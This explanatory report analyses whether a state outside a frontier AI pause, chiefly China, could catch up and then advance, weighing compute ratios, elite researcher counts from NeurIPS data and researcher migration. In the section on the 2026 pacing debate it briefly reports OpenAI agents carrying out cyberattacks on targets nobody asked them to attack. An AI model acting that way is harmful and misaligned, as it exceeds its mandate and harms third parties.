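# AI research talent and compute as limits on a state that stays out of a frontier AI pause

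## What would a holdout state need to advance past a paused frontier?

A pause in frontier AI development would be an agreement, or a set of laws, under which the companies that build the most capable AI models stop making them more capable for a time. The frontier is the most capable models that exist at a given moment, including unreleased ones. The standard worry about a pause is that a state able to build advanced AI might not join. This holdout could keep working until it reached the point where the others had stopped (the paused frontier) and then move past it alone. How quickly it could do this depends mainly on its researchers and its compute, meaning the processing capacity of AI chips. China is the usual example, because Chinese laboratories are the closest rivals of the American ones.

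### The pacing debate of 2026

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington policy institute. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons for slowing down were that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in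 call echoed by rivals*. The four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Amodei, the best-known advocate of slowing down, wants to pace frontier AI research rather than pause it. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, defines pacing as deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his main reasons was the holdout problem, since he argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

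No general pause is in force as of early December 2026, but individual companies have held back individual models. OpenAI halted the training of an advanced model in August (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*). Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data) from November until at least January. The US government has not ordered anyone to stop. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead and self-policing. Two weeks before the signing, the Speaker of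 the House, Mike Johnson, had said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China.

Officials in Beijing rejected Amodei's proposed AI slowdown within two days of his first essay, though they did not dismiss the risks. China's minister of state security had just published an essay listing six of them, including a threat to the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). But Amodei had also asked Washington to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. That request largely explains the Chinese reply (both are covered in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Eric Xu of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, said that Chinese laboratories could not yet perceive the risks that American ones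 were reporting, and so should build faster.

The refusal became more detailed at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, which the South China Morning Post covered the next day. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". According to Faisal's (2026) account of the discussion, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, Gao would restrict only systems able to exceed their design parameters or change their own objectives. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the speed of development, under strict safety rules like those of civil aviation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University was more cautious and warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set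 for it.

It is unclear how far this makes China a holdout. Advisers do not decide policy, and they rejected a slowdown led by American companies, one of whose leaders also wanted to keep chips from China. A treaty with equal terms would be a different offer. The Chinese and American governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Gao's exception for systems that alter their own objectives overlaps with Amodei's concerns. Still, public statements by Chinese officials and advisers all suggest that China would carry on if only the American laboratories stopped now.

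### Catching up and advancing alone

If the leading developers stopped, a holdout state would have two different kinds of work to do. It would first have to catch up with the level others had already reached, and only then advance with nobody ahead of it.

A developer that is catching up knows that its target is possible. It can read the leaders' papers, hire people who did the work, study the products, and train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). This spillover of knowledge spares the follower many of the failed experiments that the leader ran. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years, as a warning against counting on a lead. The comparison is fair for catching up, because Soviet physicists knew from August 1945 that an atomic bomb would work, but it is little evidence of how fast a country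 moves once it is in front.

Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that give the same capability for less compute, reduces the compute needed to match a paused frontier year after year. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model at the frontier takes 100 units of compute to train on the day of the pause, and the holdout can put together only 20. If better methods halve the requirement every year, it falls to 50 after one year, 25 after two and 12.5 after three. The holdout can then match the frontier after about two years and four months without any more chips.

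If the same holdout tries to advance past the frontier, and the next generation of models takes five times as much compute as the last, its task gets harder. When it catches up, training a frontier model takes 20 units of its compute, so the next step takes 100. Without more chips, it has to keep halving the compute required for another two years and four months. This time it has to find nearly all the improvements itself, because it has no stronger model to query and no rival's results to show which approaches are worth funding. It has to judge from small tests which ideas will work in large runs, a skill AI researchers call research taste, and spend its own compute on the ideas that fail.

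So a state could catch up to the frontier quickly but advance slowly after that. A laboratory's record of trailing the leaders closely is evidence that it can catch up, but much weaker evidence that it can advance the frontier itself, which matters most if the concern is a holdout moving ahead alone.

### The inputs and the binding constraint

Both kinds of work use the same four inputs. Researchers and engineers think of changes to a model, design the tests, interpret the results and fix what breaks. Data includes text and code, as well as the practice tasks and human feedback that developers use to train models after the first stage. Known methods are techniques that anyone competent can use, many of them described in published papers. At the start of a pause, the holdout has most of these methods too.

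Experiments, the final training run, and running the finished model for users all compete for the same chips. In experiments, researchers try out ideas, usually on models smaller than the one they mean to build. A state with plenty of chips may have few to spare for experiments if its citizens and companies are using the rest. Parrack illustrates the tradeoff with an example in which the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If China puts half of its unit into research, an American laboratory could match that half unit and leave the United States with 8.5 units for deployment against China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. A holdout that put its chips into research during a pause would have much less compute for other uses.

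Economists call an input a binding constraint when a shortage of it holds back the whole result and more of the other inputs cannot make up for it. A simple test of which input limits the holdout state is whether 10% more researchers or 10% more compute would speed its progress more.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, each of whom can design one good experiment a week, and enough chips to run 50 experiments a week. Compute limits its output, and half of the designs wait in a queue. Ten more researchers would mostly lengthen the queue, while 10% more chips would raise output from 50 experiments a week to 55. If the same laboratory had enough chips for 200 experiments a week, the number of researchers would be the limit, because they would design only 100. Extra chips would sit idle, and ten more researchers would add ten experiments a week.

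Real laboratories are more flexible than the example. When chips are short and designs are waiting to be tested, good researchers pick the most promising half or find a smaller test that teaches them the same thing, so extra talent still helps. Economists use formulas for trading researchers against compute to address how much it helps. As the example shows, whether talent or compute is the tighter limit depends on how much of each a laboratory already has. The answer could also change when a state goes from catching up to advancing alone, because it can no longer borrow other people's judgement.

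Which input limits research most is a separate question from which input a government can most easily get. China can train, recruit and reassign researchers on its own, but its supply of advanced chips depends partly on other countries' export rules. An extra 10% of one may be far harder to get than an extra 10% of the other, regardless of how much each would speed up research.

### Where China would start

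Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from about two months to a year. Asia Society puts the gap at two to three months, down from an earlier 12 to 14 months. Chi Zhang, a manager at Alibaba's cloud division, said that China was "100 days behind" (Shen 2026, *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*). Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Stanford University's AI Index compares test scores, which cannot be converted into months. It had the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 (cited in Euronews 2026, *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit*).

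None of these people is neutral, since Alibaba sells AI and Amodei wants tighter export controls. A bigger problem is that outsiders can compare only the models they can use. The frontier also includes unreleased models, and OpenAI cancelled a release in September over safety concerns, so the gap to the true frontier is probably wider than the gap to the public one. Chinese laboratories may also be holding models back, which would narrow it.

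The American lead is much larger in compute, though analysts disagree about its size. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Why America Wins* that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced chips suitable for AI, China about 15% and everyone else 10%, which makes the American lead over China 5 to 1. Parrack put the ratio at about 9 to 1 in October 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a ratio of 10 to 1, counting the total operations each side's chips can perform. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* relays a claim from within the Chinese industry that American infrastructure is one to two orders of magnitude larger, or 10 to 100 times.

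The 5-to-1 and 9-to-1 estimates differ partly because they are two years apart, and American companies bought more computing power than Chinese ones in that time. According to the AI Futures Project, Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and export controls made their compute about 60% more expensive. If American buyers paid the lower price, they bought roughly 6.4 times as much computing power that year. Purchases at that rate would raise a 5-to-1 ratio in total compute, but could never take it past 6.4. If the dates explain the whole difference between the estimates, American buying must have pulled further ahead since 2025. That is plausible, given that Astral Codex Ten describes an American boom in data centre spending with no Chinese equivalent and an advantage that is still growing.

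The remaining difference between estimates comes from what analysts count. One may count chips, while another counts the operations those chips can perform, which gives a larger share to whoever has the newest ones. Smuggled chips are hard to count, but the AI Futures Project includes an allowance for them in China's share. Chips in a third country that a Chinese company rents over the internet count toward that country if the analyst sorts by location, but toward China if the analyst sorts by user. Amodei's request for a crackdown on remote access suggests that the quantity is large enough to worry about. Ratios of 5 to 1 and 9 to 1 can therefore both be reasonable, because they may measure slightly different things. For a holdout, the count by user is more informative, as long as foreign owners keep renting to it.

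National totals also don't show how the chips are divided among companies. In the AI Futures Project's figures, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, barely 1%. The ratio of Google to DeepSeek is 15 to 1. Parrack puts the ratio between a leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart in 2026 at about 3.5 to 1. In one AI Futures Project scenario, the Chinese government pools two thirds of the country's chips in a single project. That project would hold 10% of the world's compute and the largest American company 15 to 20%, a ratio of 2 to 1 or less. A holdout that saw a pause as an opportunity would have a strong reason to pool its chips.

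The lag and the ratio give a rough estimate of when the holdout would catch up. Let *g* be the gap when the pause begins, in months of progress at the leader's old pace. Let *h* be the holdout's speed and *p* the participants' speed during the pause, both as fractions of that old pace. The holdout catches up after *g* / (*h* − *p*) months, provided that *h* is larger than *p*. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute may make research only about 1.9 times as fast, because research speed does not rise in proportion to compute. A Chinese laboratory would then move at about 53% of the leading American laboratory's pace. With a gap of six months and a complete stop, it would catch up in about 11 months. If the participants kept moving at a quarter of their old pace, it would need about 22 months. If they kept moving faster than the holdout, it would never catch up. Parrack therefore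 thinks that the United States has room for pacing, since it could use twice as much compute for research as China does, still extend its lead, and devote the rest of its compute to safety, security and deployment.

The 53% figure is the weak point. If the gap shrank from over a year to under three months, as Asia Society says, then Chinese laboratories were recently improving faster than American ones with a fraction of their compute. Spillover could reconcile the two figures, in which case 53% is too low for catching up but may be about right, or even too high, for advancing alone. Parrack's conversion is also based on compute alone, so it leaves out any difference in the number or skill of researchers on each side.

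## How many top machine learning researchers does China have?

China has roughly 10,000 top machine learning researchers, somewhat more than the United States, if a top researcher is someone with a paper at NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems). NeurIPS is one of the field's most selective conferences, and analysts who count talent usually treat its authors as the elite. Under other definitions, China has anywhere from a fifth as many top researchers as the United States to more than three times as many.

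China's number of top researchers relative to the United States matters most for catching up, while the absolute number matters most for advancing alone, when a country outside the pause can rely only on its own researchers.

### The 2025 conference

The figure of 10,000 comes from Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of its China centre published on 23 September 2026. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers for its 2025 conference, which had 25,677 authors in total. Ma and Yang traced the careers of 40% of those authors. The exact number, 10,280, appears in *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a summary of Ma's Washington Post article by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The career histories came from OpenReview, NeurIPS's submission platform, where researchers enter their own details. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI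 talent, Carnegie China finds* that Ma and Yang processed the data with AI coding tools and had people check the results.

Of the researchers traced, 40.6% worked in China and 34.2% in the United States, compared with 27.1% and 46.4% in 2022, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. If the traced researchers are typical of all 25,677 authors, about 10,400 worked in China and 8,800 in the United States.

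The share of researchers who took their first degree in China was 57%, up from 46% in 2022. Only 13% had an American first degree. China's retention rate, the share of researchers with a Chinese first degree who now work in China, rose from 57% to 69%. The American rate was 89%, South Korea's 77% and Europe's 60%. Ma and Yang attribute China's rise to plentiful jobs in its AI industry and tighter American visa rules. China still lost more researchers to other countries than it gained.

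China depends little on foreign researchers. Multiplying its origin share by its retention rate shows that about 39% of the world's elite researchers took their first degree in China and work there now. Since 41% of elite researchers work in China, fewer than one in twenty of those took their first degree elsewhere. The United States employs 34% of elite researchers, but less than 12% both took their first degree there and work there now, so about two thirds of its elite researchers took their first degree abroad. A Chinese government that stayed out of a pause would therefore probably lose few elite researchers if foreign staff went home.

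Chinese-origin researchers working in China rose from about 26% of the world's elite in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Roughly half of that gain came from training more people and half from keeping them. If only the share of elite researchers who come from China had changed, the figure would have reached 32 or 33%, and if only retention had changed, it would have reached about 32%. The gain from training looks hard for anyone outside China to reverse. In an interview for MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China’s AI talent pool* (2024), Ruihan Huang, who worked on the 2022 count, said that Chinese universities had expanded to offer some 2,000 AI majors while companies were creating jobs for the graduates.

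NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, the United States had about 60% more elite researchers in 2025 than in 2022, despite its falling share, and China had more than three times as many.

### Comparing 2019, 2022 and 2025

Carnegie took over the series from MacroPolo, a Paulson Institute think tank that closed in 2025. MacroPolo had counted authors at the 2019 and 2022 conferences. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) found that in 2019 American institutions employed nearly 60% of elite researchers and Chinese institutions employed 10.6%. Only 34% of Chinese-origin researchers worked in China, while 56% worked in the United States. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that the Chinese-origin share rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022.

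| | 2019, MacroPolo | 2022, MacroPolo | 2022, Carnegie Endowment | 2025, Carnegie Endowment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| Work in China | 10.6% | 28% | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the US | nearly 60% | about two fifths | 46% | 34% |
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese retention rate | 34% | – | 57% | 69% |

China therefore went from about a sixth of the American number to about a fifth more than it, within six years.

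The two columns for 2022 disagree slightly. The MacroPolo column gives the workplace shares that MIT Technology Review reported when the round came out. Carnegie's later version has one point less for China and several points more for the United States. The most likely explanation is that the two versions count researchers at multinational companies differently. In its 2019 round, MacroPolo assigned researchers to American institutions by headquarters location, but it used physical location to determine where Chinese-origin researchers had ended up. The choice matters because American companies run large laboratories abroad. The data company Dongbi counted 714 Microsoft AI researchers in China, 29% of Microsoft's total, according to TMTPOST's *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (2025).

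Kaiming He's career shows how the count depends on whether researchers are sorted by their employer's headquarters or by where they work. He took his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and later, at Microsoft's laboratory in the same city, co-wrote the paper on deep residual learning that Nature ranks as the most cited research of this century. Sorting by headquarters would have placed him in the United States at the time, although he was working in China.

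Counting researchers by their employer's headquarters would raise the American share and lower the Chinese one, as in Carnegie's 2022 figures. It would not explain why the Chinese-origin share also differs, at 46% against 47%, but that one-point gap is small enough to come from rounding or data cleaning. Physical location is the better guide to the talent available to a state that stays out of a pause. A pause would bind Microsoft, but its staff in Beijing could look for work at other employers there.

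The change in sample size matters more than these small differences. The 2019 sample had 675 researchers, according to Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). A random sample of that size has a margin of error of just over two percentage points either way on China's 10.6%, and almost four on the American share. The retention rate is less certain because fewer than 200 of the 675 would have had a Chinese first degree, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 27% to 41%. MacroPolo (2019) gave a range of plus or minus 10% for an early estimate of 2,788 China-educated researchers. Its *Regional Dives* also warns that some country samples in the 2022 round were very small, with fewer than 35 people for the whole Middle East.

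Carnegie also describes the 2022 sample as much smaller than its own. If it was about the size of the 2019 sample, the 14-point rise in China's share since then is still far too large to be due to chance. The size of the rise in retention is less certain and could be anywhere from six to 18 points.

With more than 10,000 people traced, random error in the 2025 figures is under one point. But the sample could be biased if it includes only people whose histories were complete enough to trace. A doctoral student has few positions to list on OpenReview, while a senior researcher has many and may leave out the early ones. Tracing could then over-represent young researchers, and so a country whose research workforce grew recently. Even a small bias would matter, because the two countries would be level if the other 60% of authors leaned towards the United States by a little more than four points.

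The Economist's own count of the 2025 conference, cited in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, found that about half of the researchers had started out in China. 凤凰网 gives the Economist's figure as 51%, against Carnegie's 57%. Random error in Carnegie's sample cannot account for the six-point gap, which suggests that the method affects the result. If 51% is right and retention is still 69%, China's share of the elite workforce falls to about 36%, close enough to the American share that it would be hard to say which country is ahead.

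*From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) avoided sampling by analysing the institutions on every accepted paper. It identified three hubs, two of which, Beijing and Shanghai, are in China. This is consistent with China having at least caught up with the United States, though a list of hubs can't confirm a six-point lead. On this measure, China has clearly gained on the United States since 2019, but whether it has moved ahead is less certain.

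### Broader and narrower counts

Estimates outside the NeurIPS series vary widely. In *DeepSeek and the New Geopolitics of AI*, a July 2025 report from the research technology company Digital Science, chief executive Daniel Hook used the company's Dimensions database of publications to estimate that China had 30,000 active AI researchers, according to Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025). By November 2026, journalists were citing Digital Science for figures of 51,000 in China and 14,000 in the United States.

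Dongbi's report, written with an investment office of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, came out the same month as Hook's. It puts the number of researchers at about 52,000 in China and over 63,000 in the United States.

At the other extreme, an academic search platform at Tsinghua University compiles the AI 2000, a list of 2,000 of the world's leading AI researchers. Caixin's *China Has Only a Fraction of the U.S.’ Top AI Research Talent* (2023) reported that the 2022 list had 232 researchers in China and 1,146 in the United States. The same article cites an estimate that nearly a million people in China were qualified to work in AI and related industries.

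| Count | Who is in it | China | US | Chinese researchers per American one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Science, later figure (凤凰网) | Active AI researchers | 51,000 | 14,000 | 3.6 |
| NeurIPS 2025, scaled up from Carnegie Endowment | Authors at one selective conference | 10,400 | 8,800 | 1.2 |
| Dongbi (TMTPOST) | Researchers behind selected papers, 2015–2024 | 52,000 | 63,000 | 0.8 |
| AI 2000, 2022 (Caixin) | 2,000 leading researchers | 232 | 1,146 | 0.2 |

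Digital Science's and Dongbi's counts of AI researchers nearly match for China but differ more than fourfold for the United States. The US gap must come from the definitions, because the country did not lose 49,000 AI researchers between the two counts. Dongbi's analysts used their own scoring system to select 96,961 papers from a ten-year window. That window includes people who published in 2016 and have since left the field. It favours the country that was strong early, and Dongbi puts China's research workforce in 2015 at under 10,000.

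"Active" seems to mean people who have published recently, which would favour the country that is growing. A database of publications in general also includes work far from the top of the field. Hook found 156 Chinese institutions that each published more than 50 AI papers in 2024, and most of those papers would never have gone to NeurIPS.

Even so, 14,000 looks too low for the United States if it is meant to count everyone doing AI research. Some 8,800 people working there had a paper at NeurIPS in 2025, which would be 63% of the country's active researchers, compared with about 20% for China. American researchers may well be more likely to publish at the top conferences, but a gap that wide suggests that the counts of active researchers and NeurIPS authors cover different kinds of people. Students are probably one reason. Times Higher Education mentions China's students and postdocs separately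 from the 30,000 active researchers, whereas the NeurIPS count includes any student with an accepted paper.

A looser threshold for who qualifies could also help explain why Digital Science's figure for China rose from 30,000 to 51,000 in 16 months, which is faster than universities can train experienced researchers. Newer data may account for part of the increase. Whatever the cause, the ratio of 3.6 to 1 is poor evidence about people who could work at the frontier.

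Dongbi's data also include citations, which give some indication of quality. American institutions had 2.28 million citations for 35,117 papers, or about 65 per paper, while Chinese institutions had 949,000 for 31,694, or about 30 per paper. This comparison overstates the difference because Chinese papers are newer on average and have had less time to be cited. The gap was much narrower for company papers, which averaged 63 citations for American firms and 55 for Chinese ones. The company figures are more relevant because frontier models come from companies, although American firms also published nearly twice as many papers as Chinese firms over the decade.

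### The very top

China does worst on the AI 2000 list, which isolates the top researchers more clearly than the larger counts do. Catching up takes many competent people, but advancing alone also takes research taste, which is probably concentrated among people near the top of any ranking.

MacroPolo uses NeurIPS authors to represent the top 20% of AI researchers, and it also tracks a narrower tier, roughly the top 2%. In 2022, researchers with a first degree from China made up 47% of the top 20% but only 26% of the top 2%, up from about a tenth of the top 2% in 2019. Researchers with a first degree from the United States made up 28% of the top 2% in 2022. Counted by where researchers worked, the United States was still far ahead of every other country in that tier.

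At least up to 2022, China's share of research was smaller in more elite tiers. This was already true at NeurIPS 2018, the first conference MacroPolo examined. Chinese-born researchers accounted for about 9% of the most elite research there and about a quarter of the tier below (MacroPolo, 2019).

NeurIPS accepted four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, which affects how to read the 2025 result. MacroPolo's "top 20%" label comes from the acceptance rate, which was 21.6% in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022. Submissions have multiplied too, so the rate barely limits how many researchers get in, and those with an accepted paper are now a much larger group. If China is still relatively stronger in the broad tier than in the narrow one, the larger group makes its position look stronger than a smaller one would.

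The top-tier figures are four years old, and lists of eminent researchers change slowly. Someone who finished a doctorate in Beijing in 2022 has had little time to become famous. China probably has more of the very top researchers in 2026 than any of these lists suggests, but how many more is unknown.

### What a count of conference papers misses

Frontier laboratories publish little of their best work, so a researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic who spends two years on an unreleased model may write no conference papers and go uncounted. American companies employ more of these researchers than Chinese companies do, so the count overstates China's strength relative to the United States. China leads the scaled-up NeurIPS count by about 1,600 people. That lead would disappear if American laboratories employed about 1,600 more researchers of that standard who don't publish than Chinese laboratories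 do. This seems quite possible, since Dongbi found over 2,500 AI researchers at Google alone, and its count includes only people who published.

Google had more elite researchers than any other institution in 2022, but Peking University and Tsinghua University held the top two places in 2025. Growth at the Chinese universities explains some of the change, and greater secrecy at Google could explain some as well, but the ranking alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

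The ranking shows how academic the Chinese total is. MacroPolo included current graduate students in its data, and Carnegie kept the same method. A doctoral student in Beijing with one accepted paper therefore counts as an elite researcher working in China, just as the head of a laboratory does. If the Chinese total contains more students than the American one, which the ranking suggests but does not prove, it overstates the number of experienced people a holdout could employ immediately. Counting students also inflates retention, because some of them will leave after they graduate.

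Moving academics into frontier work may also be harder in China. According to Dongbi, 37% of researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have ties to industry, compared with fewer than 15% of researchers at Chinese universities. The government could order more cooperation with industry, but the academics would still have to learn to run experiments on a scale that no university can afford.

Relying on one conference probably biases the count the other way. MacroPolo acknowledged from the start that NeurIPS could give only a partial picture. Researchers in computer vision and language processing have large conferences of their own, and Dongbi found that China published about 41% more vision papers than the United States. A count across all the main conferences might well show a bigger Chinese pool. Conference counts also miss most of the engineers who keep thousands of chips running together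 for months, which is essential to a frontier model but rarely leads to a paper. It is hard to know which country this omission favours, because American laboratories have more practice with very large clusters, while Chinese engineers have had to get good results from fewer and weaker chips.

Using the first degree as a stand-in for origin distorts only the figures on origin and retention, not the shares of people working in each country. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer vision researcher, grew up in Sichuan but studied at Princeton, so the rule counts her as American. Dongbi's analysts listed her among scholars of Chinese descent. The rule therefore understates how many elite researchers have roots in China. It probably also overstates the share of people from China who stay there, because it leaves out those who left at 18, and an early start abroad makes a career abroad more likely.

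These biases make China's lead among NeurIPS authors weak evidence of a lead in frontier skill. Laboratories that don't publish, the counting of students and the conference's growth all make China look stronger than it is. Only the omission of other conferences clearly makes it look weaker.

These objections weaken the absolute number less. If only one in ten of the 10,400 elite researchers in China could do useful work on a frontier model, that would still be about 1,000 people. DeepSeek's seven main papers had 356 authors in total, by the Hoover Institution's count, and over half of them had never worked or studied at an institution outside China. A pool of 1,000 could staff nearly three teams of that size without any researchers returning from abroad.

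## Are Chinese researchers abroad going home?

Few established researchers are going home. About 10% of the Chinese-origin AI researchers working in the United States in 2019 had moved back to China by 2025. The bigger change is that more graduates of Chinese universities now stay in China.

News reports often merge three movements that raise the number of researchers working in China: fewer people leave, some who left return, and foreigners move in. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a "talent reversal", and 凤凰网's November 2026 summary of a Bloomberg article says Chinese AI talent is going home in large numbers. The summary supports this with figures from China's education ministry, which counted 570,600 students leaving in 2025 and 535,600 returning. Those totals cover every subject and kind of degree, and they don't separate AI researchers leaving jobs abroad from new graduates in other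 fields.

Graduates who stay and researchers who return both add skill and labour to a holdout state, but returnees may also know how a leading foreign laboratory works, which is most useful for catching up. China's retention rate, which reached 69% in 2025, doesn't distinguish between them, because a student who has never left Beijing counts the same as a senior researcher who comes back from OpenAI.

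### A hundred researchers, six years later

Sheehan and Zhuang measured returns separately, by tracking the 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in MacroPolo's 2019 sample of 675. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 were at Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

Sheehan called America's success in keeping these people "honestly quite surprising" in a Nikkei report republished by KrASIA. The American government had given them many reasons to leave. From 2018 it restricted student visas and considered banning Chinese students, and long delays in renewing visas left many unsure whether they could finish their degrees. Prosecutors brought prominent cases against Chinese researchers, and many of those cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the government had racially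 profiled them. Even so, the group stayed at close to the rate of about 90% that had long been normal for Chinese researchers with American doctorates.

The sample has only 100 people, so the true share who returned could be from about 5% to 18%. Over six years, the observed 10% is a little under 2% a year, and even 18% would be just over 3% a year. The sample rules out a mass departure by this group, but it is too small to show whether returns sped up towards the end of the period.

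It is less clear whether younger researchers behave the same way. By 2025, 40 of the 87 who stayed were professors at American universities and 41 worked for American companies, more than half of them at one of the seven largest technology firms. Only six were still doctoral students or postdocs. People with a professorship or a senior job at Google usually have more to give up than someone who has just graduated. The group also excludes everyone who arrived after 2019, so nobody in it began a doctorate under the more recent visa rules. A Chinese doctoral student at the University of Texas told Nikkei that about 30% of the AI researchers around them go back to China. This is one student's impression, but it is three times the share in the follow-up.

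Some of the 100 may also have been too early in their careers to have returned by 2025. China AI Atlas' *Talent Flow View*, a small project still in its alpha version, uses OpenReview profiles to group 10,969 researchers by the year of their doctorate. Its analysts found that people who return typically do so seven to ten years after the doctorate. Someone in Sheehan and Zhuang's group who graduated in 2021 would reach that stage between 2028 and 2031.

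If the delay is real, returns will probably increase. The 2023 doctoral class in the Atlas data was 7.9 times as large as the 2015 one, so the number of returnees could grow severalfold by the early 2030s even if each person is no more likely to return than before. But the delay is uncertain, because the project covers only researchers with Chinese affiliations who published between 2020 and 2025. Someone who took a doctorate abroad in 2012 and stayed there may never have had such an affiliation, and omitting these people would make the older groups look more likely to return than they were.

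So far, established researchers who went home have added little to China's total. If the 2019 conference had as many authors per paper as the 2025 one, it had about 6,300 authors, including about 930 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions. A tenth of those is 93 people. By comparison, the rise in China's retention rate since 2022 accounts for about 1,750 elite researchers. Most of these 1,750 probably either never left China or came back soon after finishing a degree abroad.

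### What the flow figures measure

The Carnegie Endowment found that in 2025 the United States had 30 Chinese-origin researchers for every US-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. This looks like a large shift towards China.

The apparent shift may not be real. If the 2022 sample was about as large as the 2019 one, it contained roughly 120 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States and only two or three US-origin researchers in China. One more US-origin researcher in China could have lowered the ratio of the first group to the second from 40 to 30. The 2025 ratio is more reliable because the sample was much larger, but it still implies only about 50 US-origin researchers in China among the more than 10,000 people traced.

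Some of those 50 probably grew up in China. The count classifies researchers by where they took their first degree, so a Chinese student who takes a bachelor's degree in California and then goes home is counted as an American moving to China. 凤凰网 describes an entrepreneur with that background, Guo Yichen (spelling uncertain), who studied statistics at Berkeley, took an MBA at Harvard, and now splits his time between Singapore and Beijing. China therefore attracts even fewer foreign researchers than the ratio suggests, although its government has spent two years trying to recruit them with a visa for scientists and generous research grants (The Straits Times, *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers*, 2026).

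Carnegie also reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures appear to cover moves made over whole careers, not just that year, so a researcher who left Shanghai in 1998 and never moved again would still count towards China's loss. In the sample of 10,280 people, subtracting the number with an American first degree from the number who work in the United States gives about 2,180. The same subtraction for China gives a loss of about 1,690. Both results match Carnegie's figures to within rounding.

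The Carnegie data contain one sign that Chinese researchers are not leaving the United States in large numbers. Their share of elite researchers working there rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. The 2022 share was 38% if Carnegie started from the figure that KrASIA quotes for that year. Since the conference more than doubled in size, the number of Chinese-origin elite researchers in the United States grew by roughly three quarters.

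The most widely quoted migration figure comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). According to the report's summary, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and fell 80% in the last year alone. Lynch (2026) repeated the claim for HAI in *Inside the AI Index*, as did Rogelberg (2026) for Fortune in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*.

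The data behind the claim measure net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. Net flow can fall sharply while arrivals hardly change. If 1,000 researchers arrive in a year and 900 leave, the net flow is 100. If arrivals then fall by 8% to 920 and departures stay the same, the net flow falls by 80% to 20. An increase in departures could have the same effect even if arrivals didn't fall.

Net flow into the United States peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. These seem to be monthly averages, since every country's 2025 value gives a whole number when multiplied by 12. If so, the United States, which has 220,520 researchers of this kind, gained about 312 in 2025. Rogelberg was right to add that more of these researchers still enter the country than leave it.

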